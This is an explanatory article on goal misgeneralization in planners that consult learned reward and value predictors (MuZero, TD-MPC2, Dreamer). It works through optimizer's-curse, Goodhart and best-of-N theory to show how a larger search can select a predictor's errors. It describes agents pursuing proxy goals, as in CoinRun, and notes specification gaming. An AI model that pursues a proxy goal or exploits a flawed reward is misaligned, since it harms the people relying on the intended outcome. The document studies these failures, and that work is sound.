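# Goal misgeneralization in the learned reward and value predictors that planners consult

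## Planners, their learned predictors, and goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, even though the reward that trained it was correct. The best-known demonstrations involve agents that choose actions directly from observations, without planning. Agents that plan use a model of their surroundings to predict where several courses of action would lead, score each one, and act on the one with the best score. In many modern planners, the scores come from neural networks trained on limited experience. If the prize in a game was always beside a wall during training, a network may have learned to give high scores to walls, and a planner that relies on it will then head for walls.

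### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns how to act from a numerical signal, the *reward*. At each step $t$, the environment is in a *state* $s_t$ (such as a position on a Go board or the posture of a robot), the agent takes an *action* $a_t$, and the environment returns a new state and a reward $r_t$. A *policy* maps situations directly to actions, without comparing plans. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

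Most algorithms count near rewards for more than distant ones. The *discounted return* from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.997$, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 74% of its face value, and one a thousand steps away for about 5%. The *value* of a state is the discounted return that an agent can expect from there on. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write it $V^\pi(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent follows afterwards. The superscript is easy to overlook, but a winning endgame is worth little to a player who can't finish it.

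A *reward head* is the part of a network that predicts the immediate reward of a state or action. A *value network* predicts the total future reward from a state. It is called the *critic* in actor-critic methods, which train it alongside a policy (the actor). A *dynamics model* predicts which state follows an action. Programmers can sometimes write this model by hand, as with the rules of chess, but otherwise the system has to learn it. A *planner* is an agent, or part of one, that uses a dynamics model to compare imagined courses of action, meaning ones that are computed but not carried out, and picks the one with the best predicted score.

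The reward head is easier to train than the value network because every step of experience provides a correct example of what the head should predict. Designers have to construct a target for the value network, since a single step doesn't show the value of a state.

### One decision in MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero has all of these parts. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it separately on three board games and 57 Atari video games. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at the board games without a simulator of the rules inside its search, and it set a new record on the Atari games. Its network computes a representation function $h$, which encodes observations; a dynamics function $g$, which predicts the next state and contains the reward head; and a prediction function $f$, which contains the value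 network and a *policy prior*, a learned policy that guides which actions the search examines first.

Suppose MuZero is playing Ms. Pac-Man. The function $h$ takes the last 32 screen images and 32 actions and computes a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers that represents the current situation. This state is the root of a search tree, which grows by one node per *simulation*.

Each simulation starts by walking down the tree as it stands. At every node it takes the action that maximizes

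$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the simulations so far that took action $a$ from state $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy prior gives to the action. The factor $c$ stays between 1.25 and 1.3 at the search sizes that MuZero used. While an action has few visits, the prior strongly affects whether the search tries it. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on the predicted score. MuZero also rescales $Q$ so that the lowest and highest values in the tree become 0 and 1, so a score matters only relative to the other scores in the same tree.

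Eventually the walk reaches an action that is not yet in the tree. Then $g$ predicts the reward for that action and the next hidden state, and $f$ predicts the new state's value and a prior over the actions available there. The simulation stops at this leaf and uses the single predicted value in place of everything that might happen afterward.

The last part of a simulation is the backup. For a leaf $l$ steps below the root, the score as seen from the root is

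$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

with $r^1, \dots, r^l$ the predicted rewards along the path and $v^l$ the predicted value of the leaf. Every action on the path folds its own version of this sum into its average $Q$ and adds one to its count $N$. To take made-up numbers, let a leaf lie three steps down, with predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0 and a predicted value of 200. At $\gamma = 0.997$ the score is 9.97 plus 198.2, or about 208, and 95% of it comes from the value network. When a game is long and the tree is shallow, the value network can do nearly all of the judging.

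MuZero runs 50 simulations before each action in an Atari game, or 800 in a board game. It then picks an action at random, favouring those the search visited most at the root, and searches again from the next observation. The number of simulations is one measure of the *search budget*, or how much a planner examines before it acts.

### What MuZero's predictors learn from

MuZero learns from games it played using this same search. Training picks a moment from a stored game, runs the model forward five steps along the actions MuZero took, and compares the predictions at each step with the record. The loss is the sum of the errors in reward, value and policy, plus a small penalty on large network weights.

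For the reward head the target is the reward that the environment actually paid. For the policy prior it is the search's own choice, expressed as the share of visits that each action received at the root. The value network's target is an *n-step return*,

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

where the $u$ terms are observed rewards and $\nu_{t+n}$ is the value that the search computed at its root $n$ steps later. That search value is an average built from predicted rewards and from outputs of the value network. So the value network learns partly from its own later predictions, an arrangement known as *bootstrapping*. In Atari, $n$ is 10, and $0.997^{10}$ is about 0.97, so the system's own estimate enters the target at almost full weight. Only the ten rewards in front of it are hard fact.

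Board games, by contrast, give no reward until the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward loss and trained the value network on the final result (−1, 0 or +1). The network therefore never learns from its own estimates, but it is also the only part of the system that evaluates positions, since the policy prior only suggests moves.

Goal misgeneralization presupposes correct training feedback, and the observed rewards and final results are correct. But they cover only the states that MuZero's play has reached, so they leave open how the predictors should score other states. The hidden state is another possible source of misgeneralization. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the dynamics function learns only from the prediction of rewards, values and policies, and never has to predict an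 observation. If two objects always appeared together in training, the hidden state could track only one of them without increasing the loss.

### Which parts other systems learn

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), runs much the same tree search on the true rules of the game. The rules supply the legal moves and the next position, and when a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result instead of the network's value. Everywhere else it relies on a value network that learned from the outcomes of games the program played against itself. KataGo, a publicly available Go program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), follows the same scheme with about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. According to *Adversarial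 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's policy head learns to mimic the outcome of the tree search, and its value head learns to predict whether the agent will win.

Robots and simulated bodies have continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, so searching a tree of discrete moves suits them poorly. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC for such actions, and *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) extended it to 104 tasks with a single set of settings. The planner draws many short action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, adds some from a policy prior, and runs each through a learned dynamics model. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards along the way to the predicted value at the end. Then it shifts the distribution towards the sequences that scored well, repeats this a fixed number of times, and performs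 only the first action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

Some planners do without any learned reward. In DINO-WM, which Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, developed, the user supplies a picture of the desired end state. A fixed, pretrained image encoder turns both the present view and the goal picture into lists of features, a learned dynamics model predicts how actions would change those features, and the planner looks for the action sequence whose predicted end lies closest to the goal:

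$$\mathcal{C} = \lVert \hat{z}_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) list PLDM, V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWM and the JEPA-WMs as other planners of this kind, and they found that a longer search can make such a planner's plans worse. The user supplies the goal picture, so these planners have no reward predictor that could misgeneralize. But the learned prediction of where the actions lead can be wrong, and so can the assumption that a small distance between features means a small distance from the goal.

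*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version of Dreamer. Dreamer learns a dynamics model, a reward predictor and a critic, and trains an actor on imagined sequences 16 steps long. When it acts in the real environment, it samples from the actor "without lookahead planning".

| System | Dynamics | Immediate reward | Value of later states | Search when acting |
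|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, KataGo | true rules | none; rules score finished games | learned from results | tree search |
| MuZero | learned | learned (no reward loss in board games) | learned | tree search |
| Dreamer | learned | learned | learned | none |
| TD-MPC, TD-MPC2 | learned | learned | learned | over sampled action sequences |
| DINO-WM and similar | learned | none; distance to a goal image | none | over sampled action sequences |

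The last column uses Hamrick and colleagues' distinction between *decision-time planning*, which uses the model to select actions, and *background planning*, which uses the model to update a policy. Murphy's survey makes the same distinction and places MuZero under decision-time planning. But MuZero does both, because the search that picks its moves also provides the training target for its policy prior.

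A misgeneralized reward predictor can do harm in either kind of system. In Dreamer, the actor learns to seek whatever the predictor overrates in imagination. The agent keeps gathering real experience during training, so there is some chance that real rewards will contradict what the actor has wrongly learned. After training, the actor is an ordinary policy and no longer uses the reward predictor. A decision-time planner still consults its predictors at every step of deployment, in whatever environment it encounters. If its weights no longer change, receiving less reward than predicted does not correct the predictors.

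### Goal misgeneralization

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and competently reached the end of the level.

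Langosco and colleagues speak of goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but scores badly there, because it behaves as if some other reward $R'$ were its aim and not the reward $R$ that trained it. "As if" is vague, and they make it precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did. Either it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, or it came from a "device" $d$, a fixed policy that need not be aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

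$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. They computed both sums for a small grid of squares. A policy that walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting square moved had a probability of 0.07. They acknowledge that the sums become intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching what the agent does and finding a plausible goal that fits.

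Goal misgeneralization can occur only if the training environment is varied enough to teach robust skills and contains a *proxy concept*, a feature that went with reward in training and that the system responds to instead of what earned the reward. In CoinRun, the proxy was the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often.

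Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system and require that the system still have the capabilities the intended goal needs, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the intended behaviour. Neither definition assumes that the network contains an explicit goal. In one of their cases, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, repeatedly incurring penalties.

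The same agent failed through plain incompetence when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure to generalize, but no goal explains the behaviour. Incompetence also reduced the reward less, since an agent that does nothing or acts at random in this game usually ends with 0 or 1, while the one that competently followed the wrong bot ended well below zero.

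Goal misgeneralization is different from *specification gaming*. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explains that in specification gaming, the system exploits a reward that the designers chose badly. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by checking how the bad behaviour scores on the reward function from training. Specification gaming scores well, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, which shows that the reward function correctly specified the coin as the goal. If the designers had instead rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level, the same run would have received the full reward, and the fault would have been in their specification.

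Both definitions are based on observable behaviour, so they apply to planners unchanged, but planners make it easier to locate the fault. Langosco and colleagues remark that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding its reward. In a CoinRun agent, the two are mixed together in one set of weights. A planner has a reward head separate from its dynamics model and search procedure, so the model and search can work perfectly in a new level while the reward head assigns high reward to reaching the wall instead of the coin. The value network fits this division less neatly, because its prediction depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the agent's later actions, and an error in it could come from any of these.

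The CoinRun agents had a value network, or critic, which had also learned to assign more value to reaching the end of the level than to getting the coin. This did not affect their moves at test time, because the critic only helped train the actor, which chose every move by itself. If MuZero's search used the same critic, the critic would score the leaves of the search tree, at dozens or hundreds of imagined states before each move, and the best-scoring branches would determine what the agent does. How does the agent's behavior change when a search consults the part that misgeneralizes, instead of that part acting directly?

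## Theory: why a search over plans selects the predictor's errors

A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted score, and that score is more likely than the others to be too high. Random errors are enough to cause this, though on their own they do little harm. If the predictor has learned a proxy for the intended goal, it also makes errors that follow a pattern, and a longer search can then lead to a worse plan.

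### Random errors

Let $V$ be the true value of a plan, meaning the return it would actually earn, and let $U$ be its predicted score. The difference between them is the predictor's error $e$:

$$U = V + e$$

Suppose that $V$ and $e$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What is a plan with a score of $u$ worth on average? The two parts have the same distribution, so neither is the likelier source of a high score, and they have to add up to $u$. Each therefore averages half of it:

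$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

If the true values and the errors have different standard deviations, $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_e$, the fraction of a high score that comes from the true value is $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_e^2)$. When the errors are half as spread out as the true values, this fraction is 80%.

Suppose a planner scores 100 independent plans and picks the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top score averages about $2.51 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 3.55. The chosen plan's true value averages half of that, about 1.77. With 10,000 plans, the largest draw averages 3.85, so the top score averages about 5.45 and the true value about 2.72.

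Optimism, the predicted score minus the true score of the selected plan, has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but the selected plan's true score has also risen. With errors like these, a longer search leads the planner to choose better plans, even though it overestimates their scores by more.

Theorists usually measure such choices by their *regret*, the true value of the best available plan minus that of the chosen one. The best of 100 plans has a true value of 2.51, so the planner's regret is about 0.7. With 10,000 plans, regret rises to about 1.1, even though the chosen plan is better. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing a result with the optimum cannot show whether it is harmful or only suboptimal. They propose comparing it with a baseline, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. If doing nothing is worth 0 in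 this example, both searches are beneficial on average.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their examples and gives a short proof. In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average, and by 1.54 when there are ten options.

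Expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because the chosen option is then more likely to be the best one. It is 0.54 for true values of −1, 0 and 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) gave this figure as a correction to 0.22, which came from a faulty simulation. When neighbouring options differ by 3, the client chooses the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

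The theorem requires only that the estimates be *unbiased*: for any given set of true values, each estimate must be right on average. The errors need not be normal or independent. Let $\hat\imath$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i^*$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$U_{\hat\imath} - V_{\hat\imath} \;\ge\; U_{\hat\imath} - V_{i^*} \;\ge\; U_{i^*} - V_{i^*}$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $i^*$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $\hat\imath$. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed option, which averages zero. So the left-hand side, the optimism, averages at least zero.

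A trained reward head doesn't fit this condition perfectly. With unlimited data and a squared-error loss, it would learn the average reward of each situation it can tell apart from the others. In the normal example, it would output $u/2$ where the noisy predictor outputs $u$, and its top score would not be optimistic on plans like those in training. The curse applies to the errors that remain after training because data were limited or because the planner is scoring states unlike the training data.

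Smith and Winkler propose making the same correction by hand. The analyst averages each estimate with a prior belief about the options and chooses the option with the highest result, which removes the expected disappointment. In the normal example this halves every score, which corrects the forecasts but leaves the same plan ranked first. The correction changes the choice only if some estimates are less reliable than others and the analyst knows which. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, which is harder to answer for a planner in a new environment, where nobody has yet measured the predictor's errors.

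### Adding a proxy concept

In a variant with the same planner, one plan in every 1,000 displays the proxy concept without the thing that earned reward. For example, it might lead to a wall with a hazard beside it instead of a prize. The predictor gives this plan a score of 8, but it is worth −5. The other plans are unchanged.

A score of 8 beats almost anything that an ordinary plan can get, since even the best of 10,000 ordinary plans averages only 5.45. So the planner picks a proxy plan whenever its search includes one. A search over $N$ random plans includes none with probability $0.999^N$, and in that case the planner gets the best ordinary plan, with an average true value of $m_N$. The expected true value is therefore about

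$$0.999^N \, m_N \;-\; 5\,(1 - 0.999^N)$$

For $N = 1{,}000$, the probability of finding no proxy plan is 0.368, and $m_N$ is 2.29. The first term is $0.368 \times 2.29 \approx 0.84$ and the second is $5 \times 0.632 \approx 3.16$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the planner an expected value of about −2.3.

| Plans searched | True value, random errors only | Chance that the search includes a proxy plan | Predicted score, with proxy plans | True value, with proxy plans |
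|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 6.7 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 8.0 | −5.0 |

The true value peaks at about 1.3, when the planner compares about 40 plans. By about 350 plans, it has fallen to zero, which is no better than picking a plan at random. The predicted score rises throughout, so the planner can't detect this decline from its predictions.

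A test on training-like data would hardly show the proxy plan's error either. The error is 13, but it occurs in only one of 1,000 plans, so it contributes $13 \times 0.001 = 0.013$ to the average absolute error, while the random errors contribute about 0.80. Mean squared error is more sensitive to rare large mistakes, but the proxy plan still adds only 0.169 to the roughly 1 that comes from random errors. Both averages include these contributions only if the test contains a proxy plan, and a random sample of 100 plans has a 90% chance of containing none. In CoinRun, the proxy always matched the reward during training, so its contribution on training-like data would have been exactly zero.

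The example simplifies search. MuZero's 800 simulations in a board game are not 800 independent plans, because many of them share their first moves. MuZero also averages scores along each branch, which dilutes a single outlier. In other respects, real search can be more dangerous than random sampling. If scores rise steadily on the way to the wall, a planner like TD-MPC can reach the one plan in 1,000 by repeatedly refining its best candidates, without having to sample that plan by chance.

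### Average error and worst-case error

How much can a planner lose by trusting its predictor? Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute error on any available plan, $\hat p$ the plan with the highest score, and $p^*$ the truly best plan. The regret splits into three parts:

$$V(p^*) - V(\hat p) = \big[V(p^*) - U(p^*)\big] + \big[U(p^*) - U(\hat p)\big] + \big[U(\hat p) - V(\hat p)\big]$$

The first and last brackets are errors on single plans, so neither exceeds $\varepsilon$. The middle bracket is zero or negative because $\hat p$ has the highest score. Regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, and it can come arbitrarily close to that limit if the best plan is scored $\varepsilon$ too low and a rival $\varepsilon$ too high. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound that likewise grows with the largest error, for language models that generate $N$ answers and return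 the one that a reward model scores highest. This method, *best-of-N*, is the procedure from the worked examples with answers in place of plans.

Training reduces the average error $\delta$ over the training distribution $D$, but a rare plan can still have a large error. If a plan $p$ has probability $D(p)$, its error can be as large as $\delta / D(p)$. For example, when the average error is 0.013, a plan with probability 1 in 1,000 can have an error of 13. A plan that never occurs in training can have an error of any size.

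Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that low average error does not guarantee low regret, whatever method does the selecting. In their setting, a base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ proposes answers to a prompt $x$, and the reward model has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ on answers from that policy. How well the base policy covers the answers of a better policy $\pi^*$ matters too, and they measure this by

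$$C^{\pi^*}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular answer and the base policy proposes it 1% of the time, $C^{\pi^*}$ is 100. For any selection method, and any level $C^*$ from 16 up to the highest that the base policy allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with the stated error and a better policy with coverage no worse than $C^*$ for which the regret is at least

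$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^* \,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$$

With $C^* = 100$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, that is 0.25. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better, but the average error alone can't show whether it does. Best-of-N needs a large $N$ to find a good answer that the base policy rarely proposes, but a large $N$ also turns up more answers that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can perform optimally if coverage is good everywhere and $N$ is tuned, but that it gets worse once $N$ passes a threshold. A selection rule that discounts the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers can avoid this decline.

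For a policy, the average matters more than the maximum. If a policy takes plans about as often as they occurred in training, it takes the proxy plan once in 1,000 decisions, losing an average of 0.005 per decision. A planner that compares 1,000 plans takes it in 63% of decisions. The mistake is the same size in both cases, but the planner acts on it far more often. A policy can still fail often if it has learned to run to the wall, as it did in CoinRun. But it reaches the bad region only as often as its behaviour leads there, whereas a planner considers many places it has never been and prefers the ones with the highest scores.

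### Search-induced shift

In the worked example, the plans came from the same distribution as the training data, so selection alone caused the harm. Most planners also choose where to search, so they use the predictor to score states that were rare or absent in training. *Search-induced shift* is the difference between the states a predictor was trained on and those the planner's search leads it to score.

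In formal terms, let $D$ be the distribution of states in the training data, and let $q_N$ be the average distribution of the $N$ states that a search scores. The shift is the difference between $D$ and $q_N$, and one way to measure it is the largest ratio between them:

$$C_N = \max_s \frac{q_N(s)}{D(s)}$$

If the average absolute error in training is $\delta$, the average over the states that the search scores is at most $C_N\,\delta$. The selected state is one of these $N$ states, so its error cannot exceed the sum of all their errors. That gives

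$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert e(\hat s)\rvert \;\le\; N \, C_N \, \delta$$

where $\hat s$ is the selected state. The factor $N$ is the price of selection and $C_N$ the price of shift. In the worked example $C_N = 1$. If the search scores even one kind of state that never occurred in training, $D(s)$ is zero there, the ratio is infinite, and low training error promises nothing.

The bound is very loose. With a thousand plans, it allows an error in the hundreds, while the error in the example was about 9. It still shows that a larger budget can do harm both by comparing more scores and by reaching stranger states. A new environment also changes the states that the predictor evaluates, even if the planner considers only one plan. To isolate the effect of search, one would hold the environment fixed and measure how $q_N$ changes as the budget grows.

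### Heavy-tailed errors

Random errors did little harm in the first example partly because they followed a bell curve, under which extreme values are very rare. Extreme values are more common under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Power laws, which describe city sizes and some financial losses, are heavy-tailed. When the sum of two bell-curve variables is very large, both are usually large, but if one of them is heavy-tailed, a very large sum more likely comes from a single extreme value of that variable. If the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous score is therefore evidence of an enormous error and almost no evidence about how good the plan is.

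El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out several such cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are independent of them and follow a power law, stricter selection first raises the average true value of the selected options, then lowers it back to what it would be with no selection.

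They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the fraction of plans selected should not fall below about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true value. For a correlation of 0.99 this is 14%, roughly the same as taking the best of seven plans. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. These figures depend on the errors following a power law. With normal errors, the limit for a correlation of 0.99 is too small for any practical search to reach.

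*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two matching theorems about what happens to $V$ when a selector accepts only options with $U \ge t$ and keeps raising $t$. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite average.

In the harmful case, the error must be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for it. The true value must also have a much lighter tail than the error. More exactly, for some $p > 1$,

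$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{t^p \,\Pr(V > t)}{\Pr(e > t)} = 0$$

Then the expected true value of an accepted option tends to $\mathbb{E}[V]$, the average over all options, so unlimited selection does no better or worse on average than a random choice.

In the favourable case, the true value has no upper limit and the error has a light tail, meaning that $\Pr(e > t+1)/\Pr(e > t)$ tends to zero. The expected true value then grows without limit as the threshold rises, as in the normal example.

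Keeping the planner close to a familiar policy, as a policy prior tends to do, does not rule out freak errors when scores are heavy-tailed. Language-model developers use a penalty for this purpose, based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Kwa and colleagues show that, starting from any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, one can make the average score arbitrarily high while keeping the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This can be done by making scores above $t$ occur with a probability of about $c/t$. As $t$ grows, this adds at least roughly $c$ to the average, while the change in behaviour becomes too rare to incur much of a penalty.

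Kwa and colleagues found that the scores an open-source reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, which makes heavy-tailed errors in this model unlikely. However, sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, and language reward models may not resemble the value networks in game-playing planners.

### Errors that depend on the plan

In the worked example, the predictor's error on the proxy plan is always 13, and the plan's true value is always −5. This error is fixed rather than random and heavy-tailed, but the reassuring theorem about light-tailed errors still does not apply, because the error isn't independent of the value.

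Kwa and colleagues use another example to show why independence matters. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The predictor is exactly right about every option worth less than −1 or more than 1, but it makes normal errors with a variance of 4 on the mediocre options in between. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all the very high scores go to mediocre options, because a large error on a mediocre option is much more likely than a true value that high. The expected true value of the chosen option therefore levels off at no more than 1, however long the search runs. They suspect that this sort of dependence between error and true value is why reward models have failed under strong optimization in experiments even though their scores look light-tailed.

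El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail gets heavier as the true value falls. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected options goes to minus infinity. A test that checked only the average and variance of the errors at each level would not detect the heavier tails.

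Even ordinary bell curves can produce the reversal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true value and the error be jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high threshold $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \;\approx\; \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the fraction is the familiar one half. They assume that the true values vary more than the errors ($a > b$), which makes the fraction always positive, so selection helps. They call this *benign* because the true value keeps rising even as score and true value become less and less correlated among the top options. Without this condition, the fraction can be negative. For $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$ it is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point. The negative covariance means that worse plans receive larger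 overestimates, as the proxy plan did.

### Features that the predictor ignores

One reason a predictor's largest overestimates would fall on bad plans is that good things compete for the same resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a designer-written objective that covers only some of the features people care about. Training can leave a reward head with the same gap if a feature never varied and the head therefore learned to ignore it.

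One example is a system that recommends content. Four features matter equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of their values can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The objective includes only revenue and the quality of engagement, because these are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total value of 18.8. As the system moves attention towards the two measured features, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features equal 5. But the objective is only 10 at that point, and the system can still increase it. If diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, the system ends with both at zero and with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each. The objective and the total value are then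 both about 14.1, so the total is well below its initial 18.8.

Two theorems generalize this. Both assume that every feature has a lower limit, that true value and resource use increase continuously with every feature, and that the objective increases continuously with each feature it includes. The first theorem is that if the optimization converges to a point, every omitted feature is at its lower limit there. If an omitted feature were above its limit, the system could trade some of it for more of an included feature and score higher.

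The second concerns how much true value is lost. Suppose that, for every $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is closed and bounded. Then, for any incomplete objective and any level of value, full optimization ends at or below that level if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Loosely, the closed-and-bounded condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so harm is not guaranteed when this condition fails.

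In the example, the limit on how far a feature can fall prevents a catastrophe, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The theorems also assume that the system optimizes to completion. The first part of the optimization in the example was beneficial, and a planner with a small enough search budget might never get past that part.

### When selection is harmless

An error that every plan shares has no effect on the choice. If the value network overrates all leaves by 10, their ranking doesn't change. In Smith and Winkler's two-option example, the options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option tends to be worse than estimated. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half of the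 time, and its average error is zero.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, build this into a theory of reward learning. They split the true reward of action $a$ in situation $x$ into $f(x,a) + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the same for all actions. They measure a predictor's error after subtracting each situation's average over actions, which removes any part the actions share, and show that bounding this *centred* error is enough to bound regret. So it can make sense to train a predictor on the differences between the rewards of two actions in the same situation, instead of on the rewards themselves. At least when the predictor comes from a finite set of candidates, their error bound for the ordinary method includes a term for the predictor's failure to represent $b(x)$, and their bound for the difference method does not. For linear predictors, neither method is always better,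 because taking differences can increase the effect of noise.

Errors shared by all of a network's estimates do not always cancel in tree search. AlphaZero's search, for example, compares the network's estimates of unfinished positions with the true results of finished games. If the network overrates every unfinished position by 0.3, a line that leads to a position slightly worse than a draw looks better than a certain draw.

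Omitted features are harmless if the planner cannot change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the incomplete objective then ranks the reachable states correctly, provided it treats the omitted features as fixed at their actual levels. For example, a robot that ignores vases is safe in a room without any, however long it plans.

The remaining errors differ between plans but are light-tailed and independent of true value. They slow progress without reversing it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody should assume a predictor's errors are of this kind. Limited data, limited networks and imperfect training always leave some error, they reason, and without a mathematical description of that error, one can't tell whether it is harmless or will cause failure under strong optimization. They think harmful failure is plausibly the default, and they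 call for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI.

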